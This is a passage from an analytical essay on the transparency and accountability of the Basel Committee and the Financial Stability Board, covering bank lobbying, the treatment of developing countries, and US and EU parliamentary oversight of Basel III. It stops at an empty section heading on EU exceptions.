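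### What each body publishes

Both networks now publish drafts and comments as a matter of routine, and both keep their deliberations private.

| | Basel Committee | FSB |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on drafts | Compulsory for standards, normally 90 days | Plenary decides whether to hold one, normally 60 days |
| Comments received | Published unless the sender asks for confidentiality | The same |
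| Reply to comments | No duty in the charter | Published report on how the final text deals with them |
| Impact studies | Published, using data from banks | Published evaluations of some reforms after adoption |
| Minutes | Not published | Summaries for members only |
| Members' positions | Not published | Confidential |
| Budget and accounts | No duty in the charter to publish them | Audited accounts published each year |

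The Basel Committee has a firmer duty to consult than the FSB, which has a firmer duty to explain its decisions afterwards. In 2026, for example, the FSB published a summary of the responses to its consultation on how financial firms should use AI, together with the final text. Without a published reply, a consultation does not show outsiders whether their comments were considered. The Basel Committee often explains its main changes when it issues a final standard, but its charter does not oblige it to.

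The FSB's secrecy rules cover its discussions and the views of individual members. Members post comments on drafts under their own names on a secure website. A finance ministry can therefore read what a foreign central bank wrote about a proposal, but the parliament to which the ministry answers ordinarily cannot. The rules make an exception where a member's national law requires it to disclose information, which leaves some room for freedom of information laws.

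The FSB publishes its finances but not the names of members that oppose its recommendations. In the accounts for the year to March 2026, the FSB (2026) reported contributions of 15.2 million Swiss francs from the Bank for International Settlements and members, and spending of 13.8 million on management and staff. It also reported staff travel costs of 641,000 francs. Its secretariat has 40 people, most of them on loan from member authorities.

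The usual defence of closed meetings, that officials need room to make tentative offers, is reasonable during negotiations but weakens with time. The US Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, although they are at least as sensitive as an argument about risk weights. The networks have no comparable rule. Goodhart could describe the Basel Committee's early arguments because he had access to its records, but his history stops in 1997. Outsiders have nothing similar for Basel III and must piece the negotiations together from speeches, leaks and interviews.

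### Barr and Miller's case for Basel's procedures

The process behind the 1988 accord was much more closed. The negotiations were private, although a draft was published, and the United States and the European Community adopted the result without much further debate. The best account of how this changed is *Global Administrative Law* (2006), by the American law professors Barr and Miller. They argue that by Basel II the Committee was following something close to American "notice and comment" rule-making, which the US comptroller's office has to follow at home.

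They based this on the preparation of the 2004 accord. The Committee's first consultation paper, in June 1999, drew more than 200 comment letters. A second package, in January 2001, ran to 541 pages with its supporting documents and drew 259 comments, which the Committee posted on its website. A third, in 2003, drew 187. Alongside the consultations, the Committee ran four studies of how the proposals would affect banks' capital, using data from more than 350 banks in over 40 countries, and published the results.

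The Committee also changed the text. It lowered the charge for loans to small businesses, as Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had publicly demanded, and dropped a proposed minimum charge for operational risk, the risk of losses from events such as fraud or computer failure. Barr and Miller say they cannot tell whether the comments or the regulators' own discussions caused these changes, and suspect both did. Schröder's demand illustrates the difficulty, since a head of government can reach a central bank without submitting a comment letter.

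Their case is weakest on who took part. Large financial firms sent most of the comments, and only one of the 259 responses in 2001 came from a community group. When the American agencies themselves consulted on the Committee's draft in 2003, they received only 125 comments, but more than 25 came from community organisations, many of them worried about investment in poorer neighbourhoods. The agencies had also asked what position they should take in the Basel negotiations, a limited version of what Public Citizen wanted. Community groups seem much more likely to comment when a regulator they know asks about effects at home than when a committee in Switzerland publishes several hundred pages.

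The resemblance to American rule-making also had legal limits. The Committee consulted on Basel II because it chose to, and nobody could go to court if it ignored a serious objection. The 2013 charter partly fixed this by making consultation on standards compulsory. But the Committee's own overseers can amend the charter, and no outside body enforces it.

Later scholars have largely accepted the description but questioned how widely it applies. The legal scholar Maziar Peihani, in a 2016 book on the Committee's governance and accountability after the financial crisis, credits it with real procedural improvements but still finds it lacking in transparency and participation. Gonzalez-Watty's five exchanges support Barr and Miller's claim that comments could matter. He also found that critics who spoke the regulators' language had an advantage, which fits the small number of community groups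 in the comment files. Barr and Miller wanted the process to open up further too. All three accounts agree that the Committee has improved a great deal since 1988 and that most of the people who use its procedures are specialists, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to the improvement.

Events since then support one part of the 2006 argument, that domestic comment procedures do more than approve what regulators have already agreed abroad. Michael Barr later became the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision and led the 2023 American proposal to complete Basel III. The proposal stalled after heavy criticism in the domestic consultation.

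### Who has gained a seat, and who has none

The Basel Committee consulted outsiders well before it admitted them. Sixteen non-member supervisory agencies, some from developing countries, helped draft the *Core Principles* of 1997. For Basel II, the Committee set up a liaison group with non-member supervisors, the IMF and the World Bank, which produced a simplified option for calculating capital. Barr and Miller found it ironic that the closed negotiations of the 1980s produced an accord that more than 100 countries adopted, while the more open Basel II negotiations produced rules too complicated for most developing countries to apply in full. They concluded that these countries could rightly ask for places on the Committee.

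In November 2008, in response to the financial crisis, the G20's leaders called on standard-setting bodies to review their membership. During 2009 the Basel Committee grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27, adding Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, among others. Under its charter, the Committee judges new applicants by how important their banking sectors are to international financial stability. This criterion suits a body concerned with crises that cross borders, but it gives a country whose banks matter mainly at home no claim to a seat, however closely that country follows the Committee's rules.

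Countries without a seat can take part in the Basel Consultative Group, which is meant to hear of new initiatives early, or send observers to working groups. The FSB committed to regional outreach in its original 2009 charter, and its more elaborate system of six Regional Consultative Groups now brings in about 70 other jurisdictions, according to an FSB notice on the financial news site Mondo Visione. An official from an FSB member and one from a non-member co-chair each group. For instance, the governors of the South African and Zambian central banks co-chair the group for sub-Saharan Africa, according to the FSB's *Organisation Chart* (2025).

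The groups may give the FSB their views on its plans, but most non-member officials see the Plenary's papers only after the Plenary has discussed them. Under the guidelines, the secretariat shares the papers with the groups within 14 days after the meeting, and any member can object to sharing a particular paper. Among non-members, only the co-chairs receive the papers in advance, and only if the FSB invites them to attend. Other non-member officials may still have commented on an earlier draft or joined a working group. The FSB seems to recognise that the arrangement needs work. In 2026 it appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, governor of the Saudi central bank, to advise on how the groups could contribute more, according to its *Governance* page.

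Roughly half of the world's countries are neither members nor part of a consultative group, and the FSB's charter provides only for "outreach" to them. Pakistan and Nigeria, each with more than 200 million people, have no seat in the Committee or the Plenary, and South Africa is the only African country with a seat in both. Legislators, depositors and borrowers have no place in either body. The FSB's chair may invite private-sector representatives to particular Plenary sessions, after consulting the members.

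### Accounting standards from another body

An outsider with full access to the Basel Committee could still influence only part of what determines a bank's capital ratio. Jan Riepe, who studies bank regulation, notes that the capital rules rest on accounting standards made by a separate, private organisation, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The Committee decides what counts as capital and how to weigh risks, but in most member jurisdictions the calculation starts from figures in accounts that follow the IASB's rules. In the United States, the IASB's American counterpart, also private, sets the accounting standards for banks.

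A new accounting standard can lower a bank's capital ratio substantially even when the Basel standard has not changed. A bank with $28bn of core capital and $400bn of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 7 per cent. If new accounting rules require it to recognise $2bn more in expected loan losses, its capital falls to $26bn and its ratio to 6.5 per cent, leaving tax aside. Regulators can soften the effect, as the Basel Committee did when it allowed banks to phase in the impact on capital of the IASB's expected-loss rules from 2018.

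The IASB publishes its own drafts for comment and debates standards in public meetings. In that respect it is more open than the Basel Committee, although it is a private body and the Committee is a public one. But it writes its standards mainly for investors, who want an accurate picture of a company, while supervisors care more about whether a bank can survive a bad year. Someone who objects to a capital requirement may therefore have to work out whether to complain to the IASB or the Basel Committee. The IASB also has a seat in the FSB's Plenary, where accounting and banking standard-setters meet in private.

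### What the G20 does with the FSB's reports

The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, writes to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meetings. In his letter for the meetings of 31 August and 1 September 2026, he warned of a disorderly fall in markets, weaknesses in government debt and private credit, and advanced AI models that could change the speed and scale of cyber attacks (FSB, 2026). In his October 2025 letter, he introduced a set of reports, including one on cross-border payments, and announced a shift in emphasis from writing policy to monitoring and helping with implementation (FSB, 2025).

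The G20's clearest influence is over the FSB's agenda. It asked for the programme on cross-border payments in 2020, and the South African presidency's request led to the review of implementation that Quarles chaired. The G20 can also give the FSB political weight. At their New Delhi summit in September 2023, G20 leaders endorsed the FSB's recommendations for regulating crypto-assets, which made it harder for a finance ministry to treat them as only the opinion of technical experts.

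There is less evidence that anyone in the G20 examines the reports closely. The G20 has no permanent staff to check them, and the FSB's guidelines call for the Plenary to discuss documents for the G20 at least seven days before ministers meet, which may leave little time for independent scrutiny. Ministers debate in private and usually respond in a communiqué, often with a sentence welcoming a report. In 2022 and 2023 they repeatedly failed to agree on a full communiqué because of the war in Ukraine, and the presidency issued a summary in its own name instead.

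Most of the people who receive the FSB's reports also helped to approve them. Bailey, who chairs the FSB, writes to a group he belongs to as governor of the Bank of England, and nearly every G20 finance ministry and central bank has its own seat in the Plenary. They can ask the FSB hard questions, but they could have asked most of them earlier, as members. The exception is the African Union, which joined the G20 in 2023 and has no seat in the FSB.

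## Do the rules favour large banks and rich countries?

Large financial firms send most of the letters that the Basel Committee receives about its drafts. Officials can ignore those letters, so this does not show that the firms get their way. The more serious charge is regulatory capture, which happens when regulators move a rule towards what one group asked for and this harms other people. If a bank points out a mistake in a formula and the Committee corrects it, that is not capture, because the rule moves towards the bank's position without hurting anyone.

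### Why comment letters cannot prove capture

In *When Does Finance Win?* (2022), the political scientist Sébastien Commain argues that a group has influenced a rule only if the final text differs from the proposal, the change goes in the direction the group wanted, and the group's lobbying caused it. Researchers can check the first two conditions by comparing documents. The third is much harder to establish, because officials may have made the change because of an impact study or a call from another government.

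The letters also leave out a lot of lobbying. While the Committee was completing Basel III, its groups met with large industry associations, according to *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. If a bank persuades officials before they write the first draft, a comparison of drafts will not show that influence.

Figures from American rule-making give an idea of how much comment letters can show about influence. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that analyse public comments, used a language model to classify 1,000 pairs of a comment and a provision that an agency had changed or added after consultation. In 13.8 per cent of pairs, the final rule adopted specific wording from the comment, and in another 15.8 per cent the agency addressed the same concern in its own words. In the other 70 per cent, the agency rejected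 the suggestion or there was no sign of influence. Even matching wording is weak evidence of influence, since an agency may have heard the same phrase from several people.

Regulators' internal papers would be better evidence. The GAO read nearly 600 of them, but the public version of its report leaves out what American officials did in response to outside input, because the agencies classed those passages as sensitive.

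### How large banks came to use their own models

The best-documented case of the rules favouring large banks is Basel II, which allowed them to estimate their own risks. The political scientist Ranjit Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, reconstructed the history of this provision from Committee documents, press reports and interviews. The main campaigner for it was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington-based association of large banks. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Basel Committee from 1977 to 1988, had helped to found the IIF.

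The IIF had already won a similar argument about market risk. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for the capital banks should hold against trading losses. The IIF objected that it ignored the more sophisticated models banks already used. These "value-at-risk" models estimate a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. In 1995 the IIF and the Committee began a confidential dialogue. Within months the Committee accepted the models, although its own tests had found that different banks' models produced very different capital requirements for the same portfolio.

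The IIF began asking for similar treatment of loans in November 1997. Regulators were sceptical. When the Committee announced its review of the 1988 accord in September 1998, Bank of England economists presented a study that found "significant hurdles" to relying on banks' internal ratings. Two Federal Reserve economists concluded that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than regulators had assumed. The Committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, discussed the idea in a few paragraphs.

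The IIF published a report defending the models in February 2000 and also lobbied the Committee in private. Lall writes that by the middle of that year every member had accepted the idea and the Committee's credit risk group was working on it informally with the IIF. The second draft, in January 2001, set out the approach in detail. Many smaller banks noticed it only then, and an official of an American association of community banks complained that the approach was already "set in stone" by the time they got involved.

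One of the Committee's stated aims for Basel II was to keep at least the existing level of capital in the banking system, but impact studies suggested that the accord would not do so. American regulators estimated that minimum capital requirements for banks using the most advanced approach would fall by an average of 15.5 per cent. The Committee's own study found falls of up to 26.7 per cent for such banks and a rise of 1.7 per cent for banks using the standard percentages. These results appeared in 2006, two years after the Committee agreed the accord.

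The gap was especially wide for securitisations, in which a bank bundles loans and sells claims on the bundle. The 1999 draft gave the highest-rated claims a risk weight of 20 per cent for all banks. After the IIF and a securitisation industry group objected, the Committee cut the weight to 7 per cent for banks on the advanced approach and left it at 20 per cent for the others. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, a $100m claim needed $0.56m of capital at a large bank and $1.6m at a small one.

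The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed that the models had missed some of the largest risks. Highly rated securitisations were among the assets that lost the most. According to the economist Martin Hellwig, whom Lall cites, some large banks had reported core capital of 10 per cent of risk-weighted assets when their equity was only 2 per cent of total assets. A bank with $1,000bn of assets and $20bn of equity could reach 10 per cent if its models cut its risk-weighted assets to $200bn. A former Committee member told Lall that the regulators had cut capital requirements for trading too far, and that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

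Regulators had not fully implemented Basel II when the crisis began, so the crisis was not a clean test of it. American banks were still calculating their credit risk under the 1988 rules. But large banks were already using value-at-risk models for trading, and people had been warning about those models for years. Bankers Trust, an American bank, estimated a daily trading loss that it should have exceeded on only one day in a hundred, or less than once a quarter. In a single quarter of the late 1990s, it reported larger losses on five days.

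The first version of Basel III, in 2010, let banks keep using their own risk models. The 2017 reforms restricted that use. According to the GAO, they limit the estimates that banks may feed into their credit risk models, end the use of models for operational risk, and tighten supervisors' approval of trading models. The output floor also limits how far models can lower a bank's total capital requirement. These changes partly reversed the reliance on models, although Lall had argued that reversal becomes nearly impossible once regulators and banks have invested in an approach. The reforms came 13 years after Basel II, and some jurisdictions have still not put them into force.

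The reversal also had a competitive motive. The GAO found that one of the American members' two main priorities was to bring the rules for foreign banks closer to the requirements American banks already faced. Large American banks had a floor under domestic law, so an international floor would cost their European rivals more.

### What the studies of lobbying found

Lall attributes the banks' success mainly to timing, because large banks learned the Committee's agenda early through personal contacts and shaped the proposals before others arrived. He thinks this advantage matters only when national legislatures do not seriously examine the result, and he argues that they rarely examine technical capital rules seriously. He found the same pattern in Basel III. In 2010 the IIF estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the eurozone, the United States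 and Japan by 3.1 per cent by 2015. The Committee and the FSB put the loss at 0.38 per cent over five years, but the governors still decided against much higher requirements.

His evidence that the IIF lobbied early and that the Committee moved towards its position is strong, but his verdict that Basel III failed is harder to accept in full. He counts the rise in the core capital requirement from 2 to 7 per cent as a disappointment because economists at the Bank of England thought the best level was at least twice as high. That is a fair criticism of the rule, but a captured committee would hardly have more than tripled the requirement over the industry's objections.

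Kevin Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied Basel II through archives and interviews and reached a more cautious conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the policymakers, but access did not always bring influence, and their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns aimed at the Committee and at regulators in Canada, Germany, Japan, the UK and the United States. Campaigns did much worse when businesses disagreed, and no single condition guaranteed success. Lall and Young disagree partly because Lall started from the parts of the accord that had gone wrong, while Young started from the lobbying campaigns, including those that failed.

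Later researchers tried to measure influence across many rules at once. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 issues from Basel II and Basel III. It compared the positions of British, American, French, German and Japanese regulators, taken mostly from leaks to the trade publication Risk.net, with the comment letters of each country's largest banks.

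Regulators opposed a proposal in 36 cases, and in every one their country's largest bank opposed it too. In 83 other cases the bank objected and its regulator did not, so regulators agreed with the bank in about 30 per cent of the cases where it objected. The link was stronger when a rule would hurt the home country's bank more than its foreign rivals, and among regulators who had previously worked for large banks. Small banks' views made no difference once the analysis took account of the largest bank's position. Andreas Dombret, who oversaw banking supervision at the German central bank, called output floors a reasonable approach in October 2015 but opposed one in November 2016.

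If the researchers found no report of a regulator's position, they recorded the regulator as not opposing the rule, so the 83 cases may include some quiet opposition. The data also depend on what someone chose to leak. And a regulator may agree with a bank because both know the local market, which the paper concedes it cannot fully separate from capture. The study does provide good evidence that regulators often defend their largest bank against foreign competition. The Committee weakened, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals, mostly ones that affected different countries' banks unevenly.

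Commain used software to classify the topic and tone of comment letters that the Committee and the European Commission received on Basel III. He then compared the original proposals with the final international and European rules. The financial industry won a significant concession on 12 of the 26 issues in his main analysis. The results differed sharply depending on how complicated the issue was and whether G20 leaders had repeatedly called for stricter rules on it.

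| Type of issue | Industry won a significant concession | Industry did not |
|---|---|---|
| G20 had repeatedly called for stricter rules | 1 | 9 |
| G20 had not | 11 | 5 |
| Complex | 10 | 3 |
| Not complex | 2 | 11 |

The numbers are small, and some of the concessions may have come from EU lawmakers rather than the Committee, but the results fit both earlier accounts. Like Lall, Commain finds that the industry won concessions on the two liquidity rules, which require banks to keep enough cash and stable funding. On the leverage ratio, a limit on borrowing that ignores risk weights, he finds only limited concessions, whereas Lall saw the Committee give in. The best reading of the four studies is that large banks have a lasting advantage, greatest on technical questions that politicians ignore, but do not control the outcome.

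### What Basel II meant for poorer countries

A rule that favours large banks does not necessarily favour one rich country. Some scholars have attributed Basel II to American power, but Lall points out that Congress criticised American regulators for putting American regional banks at a disadvantage. Poorer countries complained instead that hardly any of their banks could use the advanced approach and that many of their borrowers had low credit ratings.

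Stijn Claessens, Geoffrey Underhill and Xiaoke Zhang made this argument in *The Political Economy of Basle II: The Costs for Poor Countries* (2008). In Lall's summary, they claimed that large banks based in the Committee's member countries had too much influence, and that the accord was biased against low-rated governments, companies and banks, most of them in developing countries.

The rules could have this effect through their risk weights. Under the 1988 accord, a bank needed $8m of capital for a $100m loan to any company. Under Basel II's standard percentages, it needed $1.6m if the company had a top rating and $12m if its rating was very low. A bank that has to hold more capital against a loan will usually charge more for it or lend less.

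Defenders of Basel II could reply that low-rated borrowers default more often, and that the 1988 rules had required too little capital for loans to them. The extra capital is unfair only if it is more than the extra risk justifies. The economist Stephany Griffith-Jones argued that it was, because loans in rich and poor countries rarely go bad at the same time, so a bank that lends to both is safer than the rules assumed. The debate was mostly about predicted costs, since few countries had much experience of the accord before the crisis, and the size of the harm remains uncertain.

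There is firmer evidence that the Committee discounted poorer countries' objections. In 2001 India's central bank warned of a "significant increase" in capital charges for banks in developing countries. China's central bank said that the proposals mainly met the needs of large, complex banks in the G10 countries, and South Africa's banking association made a similar point. When officials from five large developing countries protested at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, the Committee's chair, William McDonough, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The Committee was more receptive to the German chancellor's demand about small-business loans.

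The legal scholar Kern Alexander, in *Global Financial Governance and Banking Regulation*, links these results to who took part in making the rules. Banks with years of data on defaults could use it to lower their capital requirements, but most banks in developing countries had none. He also argues that the rules let banks hold too little capital in good times and demanded too much in bad times, which did the most harm in economies prone to booms and busts. He thinks wider participation could have softened the worst effects of the crisis. This is plausible for developing countries, which had raised the right objections. But officials from rich countries had also heard warnings about the models and went ahead anyway.

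### Trade finance under Basel III

Trade finance is a test of whether poorer countries did better under Basel III. An exporter who does not trust a foreign buyer can ask for a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay once it receives the shipping documents. If the exporter does not trust that bank either, a larger international bank can guarantee the payment. Companies in poor countries depend heavily on these guarantees.

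Banks and trade bodies objected to three rules in particular:

- The new leverage ratio counted a letter of credit at its full value, although the risk-weighted rules counted short-term ones at 20 per cent. At a ratio of 3 per cent, a $1m letter needed $30,000 of capital instead of $6,000.
- The advanced approach generally treated a loan or guarantee as lasting at least a year, while most letters of credit last a few months.
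- Under the standard percentages, a claim on an unrated bank could not have a lower risk weight than a claim on its government. If the government had no rating either, the weight was 100 per cent.

The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, collected data from banks to show that they rarely lose money on trade finance. The World Trade Organization and the World Bank also took up the issue, and in 2010 the G20 asked for a review of the effect on poor countries. In October 2011 the Committee waived the one-year minimum for certain letters of credit. It also removed the link to the government's risk weight for trade finance claims on banks in low-income countries. It at first refused to change the leverage ratio, but in January 2014 it adopted the 20 per cent figure for short-term letters of credit there too.

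The Committee therefore changed all three rules in the direction that poorer countries needed. But large international banks, which sell the guarantees, wanted the same changes and supplied much of the evidence. No important business group opposed them, and Young found that lobbying works best in that situation. Clara Brandi, in *The Transnational-Domestic Governance of Financial Market Regulation*, used the public comments on Basel III to study how trade finance fared, with special attention to the role of rising powers. The case is capture by the definition above only if the lower requirements left banks taking risks that others would have to pay for, and the default data suggest that this danger was small. But the episode gives poor countries little reason to expect similar changes when their interests conflict with those of the large banks.

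### Industry data and domestic lobbying

Regulators have good reason to keep talking to banks, because nobody else has the data. For the impact studies on the final Basel III rules, national regulators collected figures from banks that took part voluntarily, and the Committee's analysts applied different proposed risk weights to those figures. Officials who refused to deal with the industry would have to set requirements without this information.

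Data supplied by banks do not always help them. The impact studies that predicted a large fall in capital under Basel II relied on banks' own figures, as did much of the later evidence that different models gave inconsistent results. The need for data therefore explains why banks have access to the Committee, but not why the Committee decides as it does. The Committee accepted value-at-risk models after its own tests had found them inconsistent, and it agreed Basel II before it had the results of the last two impact studies.

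Defenders of the Committee also point out that banks lobby national regulators at least as hard, and recent American experience supports them. The 2023 proposal to complete Basel III would have stopped the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk and, according to the GAO, raised capital requirements for most banking groups with at least $100bn in assets. *Most public comments oppose proposed capital standards* (2024), an article in the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal*, reports that the law firm Latham & Watkins analysed 356 comment letters on the proposal and found that more than 97 per cent opposed it or raised concerns. According to a comment letter from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, the agencies made new proposals in 2026 to implement the remaining reforms. The agencies estimated that their new capital proposals would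 reduce large banks' requirements overall. The government had also changed between the two versions, so the difference cannot be attributed to lobbying alone.

Moving decisions from Basel to national capitals would therefore not reduce the banks' influence. But the present arrangement gives large banks two chances to weaken a rule, when the Committee negotiates it and when their own government implements it. India's central bank had no seat on the Committee in 2001. It could at most decline to apply the rules at home, and it had no say in how American or European regulators treated loans to Indian borrowers.

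## Can parliaments control what their regulators agree abroad?

India's central bank could at least decline to apply Basel II at home. Defenders of regulatory networks often treat this power to refuse as enough control, since a parliament can reject a standard it dislikes.

Refusal comes late, however, and a parliament can control its regulators earlier. Before the talks, it can give them a mandate that sets out what to seek and what not to concede. During the talks, it can demand information through reports, hearings or access to drafts. The US Congress had all of these powers over trade agreements under a 2015 statute whose main provisions lapsed in 2021. It set objectives for negotiators, required 90 days' notice before talks began, let its members read the draft texts, and could approve or reject the finished agreement but not amend it. Legislatures in the United States, the EU and the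 UK have much less power over talks on bank capital.

| | Mandate before the talks | Information during the talks | Refusal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A general instruction in a 1983 statute | Regular hearings; a duty to report before agreeing a standard exists for insurance but not for banking | Congress can overturn rules or legislate; it has overridden parts of Basel but never rejected a whole accord |
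| European Union | None; Parliament has passed non-binding resolutions | No formal duty to report on Basel talks | Parliament and the Council must pass the main rules, and have changed them |
| United Kingdom | None | Committees examine published drafts and question regulators | Parliament can rewrite the regulator's statute but does not vote on its capital rules |

### Congress and the Basel accords

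Congress came closest to giving regulators a negotiating mandate in the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. After the Latin American debt crisis, the Reagan administration asked for more money for the IMF, and many members resented what looked like a rescue of careless banks. Congress approved the money, but in the same package it required the banking agencies to set minimum capital levels. It also told the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks' capital. American banks complained that stricter rules at home would help their Japanese rivals, which gave the regulators another reason to seek an international deal. The US regulators agreed a common approach with the Bank of England in January 1987, and the Basel Accord followed in 1988. Congress had set the direction of the talks, but the regulators chose the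 8 per cent ratio and the risk weights.

Basel II met more resistance in Congress. In 2003 members of both parties introduced a bill requiring the banking agencies to agree on a common American position in a committee that included the Treasury. They introduced another in 2005, when preliminary figures showed how far the accord would cut large banks' capital requirements. Neither bill became law. But in September 2005 the agencies postponed Basel II by a year and announced limits on how far any bank's requirement could fall during the first three years. The figures had also alarmed some regulators, especially at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Congress.

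Congress has rejected parts of Basel by statute, sometimes as a by-product of other aims. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis, required the agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules because the rating agencies had badly misjudged mortgage securities. Basel's standard percentages depend heavily on ratings, so American regulators had to find substitutes. In 2014 the Committee's peer reviewers graded the United States "largely compliant" overall but "materially non-compliant" on securitisation, partly because of the ban on using ratings, which the United States nevertheless kept.

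In January 2017 Patrick McHenry, vice chair of the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to Janet Yellen, asking the Federal Reserve, which she chaired, to stop negotiating international standards until President Trump had appointed new officials. He objected that it was negotiating with "global bureaucrats in foreign lands" without transparency or authority. Yellen replied that the Federal Reserve had the authority and that international standards had no effect in the United States until US agencies adopted them through ordinary rule-making. The talks went on, and that December the Federal Reserve joined the consensus on the final Basel III package. A letter from one member has no legal force, and Congress as a whole never told the Federal Reserve to stop negotiating.

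A 2018 banking statute requires the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to study how a final global capital standard for insurers would affect American consumers and markets, and to report to Congress, before they support the standard. A 2023 bill, the American FIRST Act, would have required banking agencies to report to Congress before issuing major rules that followed the recommendations of bodies such as the Basel Committee. The House Financial Services Committee approved it that July, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The insurance statute is better timed, because it requires a report before the agencies agree to a standard abroad, while the bill would have required one only afterwards.

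### The final Basel III rules in the United States, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed rules to complete Basel III. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20 per cent, and that the banks persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider. In March 2024 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, told the House Financial Services Committee that he expected broad and material changes. That September Michael Barr, who led the work, outlined a version that would have roughly halved the increase for the largest banks, but the agencies never formally proposed it.

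Donald Trump won the presidential election two months later. Barr stepped down as vice chair for supervision early in 2025 but stayed on as a governor. He said he wanted to avoid a legal fight with Trump, who had reportedly planned to remove him from the post. His successor, Michelle Bowman, had voted against the 2023 proposal.

On 19 March 2026 the agencies published three new proposals, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as formally rescinding the 2023 framework. Banks with at least $700bn in assets now calculate their capital requirements in two ways. The first proposal would replace these with a single calculation that uses standard methods for credit risk and other risks (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Another would change how the Federal Reserve measures the extra capital that the largest and most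 complex banks must hold.

The Federal Reserve (2026) expected requirements to fall modestly for large banks and moderately for smaller ones, and said capital would remain well above its level before the financial crisis. Estimates depend on what they include. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* gives a cumulative fall of close to 6 per cent, or $60bn, in the main loss-absorbing capital of the biggest banks. A Federal Reserve official put the fall in core capital across all banking groups at $20bn to $21bn, excluding separate changes to stress tests and a limit on borrowing. Barr called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise".

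Asharq Al-Awsat puts the reduction for large banks at about 4.8 per cent. A typical large bank that has to hold $100bn today would need about $120bn under the 2023 plan and $95.2bn under the 2026 one. The two plans also differ on matters outside Basel III, but regulators presented both as completing the same 2017 package. The size of the gap suggests that who runs the domestic agencies matters at least as much as what their predecessors agreed in Basel. Barr argued that the United States could adopt the Basel III reforms without materially weakening its capital rules.

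Congress influenced this outcome without voting on it. Its members wrote letters and questioned officials at hearings, and a change of president brought in a regulator with different views. Not all members pressed for stricter rules, and in June 2026 some asked why the Federal Reserve had not adopted the banks' preferred way of easing the extra charge on the largest banks. Bowman answered that the proposal was a compromise.

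The rules were still not final in late 2026. Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, reported on 17 November that the Federal Reserve was calling them pending in its defence to a lawsuit. Bowman told the House Financial Services Committee that the rules were long overdue and that she expected to complete them shortly, according to Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*. Banks had reason to want a quick vote with support from both parties, because some executives feared that a later Democratic government would reverse a rule that only Trump's appointees had backed, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in the month before the congressional elections. Lisa Cook and Philip Jefferson, two governors appointed by Democratic presidents, had voted to publish the proposals without committing themselves on the final text.

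### The European Parliament

The European Parliament has a stronger formal power to reject what regulators agree abroad than Congress uses in practice, because the EU puts most of its capital rules into legislation that both Parliament and the Council of national ministers must pass. Parliament has little influence before the legislation reaches it. *The (multilevel) articulation of the European participation in international financial fora* (Fromage, 2021) found no formal procedure for coordinating the European position before Basel meetings or reporting back afterwards.

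The European Central Bank (ECB) has two memberships in the Basel Committee, one as a central bank and one as a supervisor. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, and the European Banking Authority attend only as observers. Eight of the EU's 27 countries also have their own seats. (Fromage counts seven, leaving out Sweden, whose central bank governor now chairs the Committee.) By 2019 the European members and observers usually held a teleconference before important meetings.

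Members of the European Parliament can get some information from the ECB's annual reports, which describe the bank's work in international bodies even though its agreement with Parliament does not require this. They can also question the head of the European Banking Authority. Fromage used a freedom of information request to obtain minutes of the Economic and Financial Committee, a group of EU and national officials that discusses Basel matters, but the minutes did not show which government had taken which position.

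In an April 2016 resolution on the EU's role in international financial bodies, the European Parliament insisted that it and the national parliaments should not be reduced to "mere rubberstamping". (Fromage dates the resolution to 2015, when the procedure began.) It proposed an agreement with the other EU institutions to set up a "financial dialogue". Parliament would discuss guidelines for the European position before major negotiations, and the Commission would report back regularly on how it had followed them. Fromage found in 2021 that nobody had taken the proposal further and that it seemed to have dropped off the political agenda. *The European Union in the Transnational Financial Regulatory Arena* (2019) places Parliament's efforts in a wider shift since the crisis, from trust in technocrats to distrust and political argument.

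EU law would make a binding mandate difficult. The treaties forbid the ECB to take instructions from other EU institutions or from governments. The European Parliament could at most bind the Commission, which is not a full member of the Basel Committee. National central banks and supervisors are usually legally independent too, which Fromage identifies as one reason the Committee is so hard to control.

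Parliament tried political pressure instead in November 2016, when the negotiations over the output floor were at their most difficult. It passed a resolution saying that the final reforms should not significantly increase overall capital requirements or unduly penalise European banks' business models. EU finance ministers had taken a similar position that summer. The governors and heads of supervision endorsed the package a year later. In 2019 the European Banking Authority estimated that it would raise European banks' minimum requirements by about 24 per cent on average if the EU adopted it without exceptions. The resolution may have helped negotiators who wanted a lower floor, but it clearly did not decide the result.

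### Exceptions in EU law and the grade of 2014

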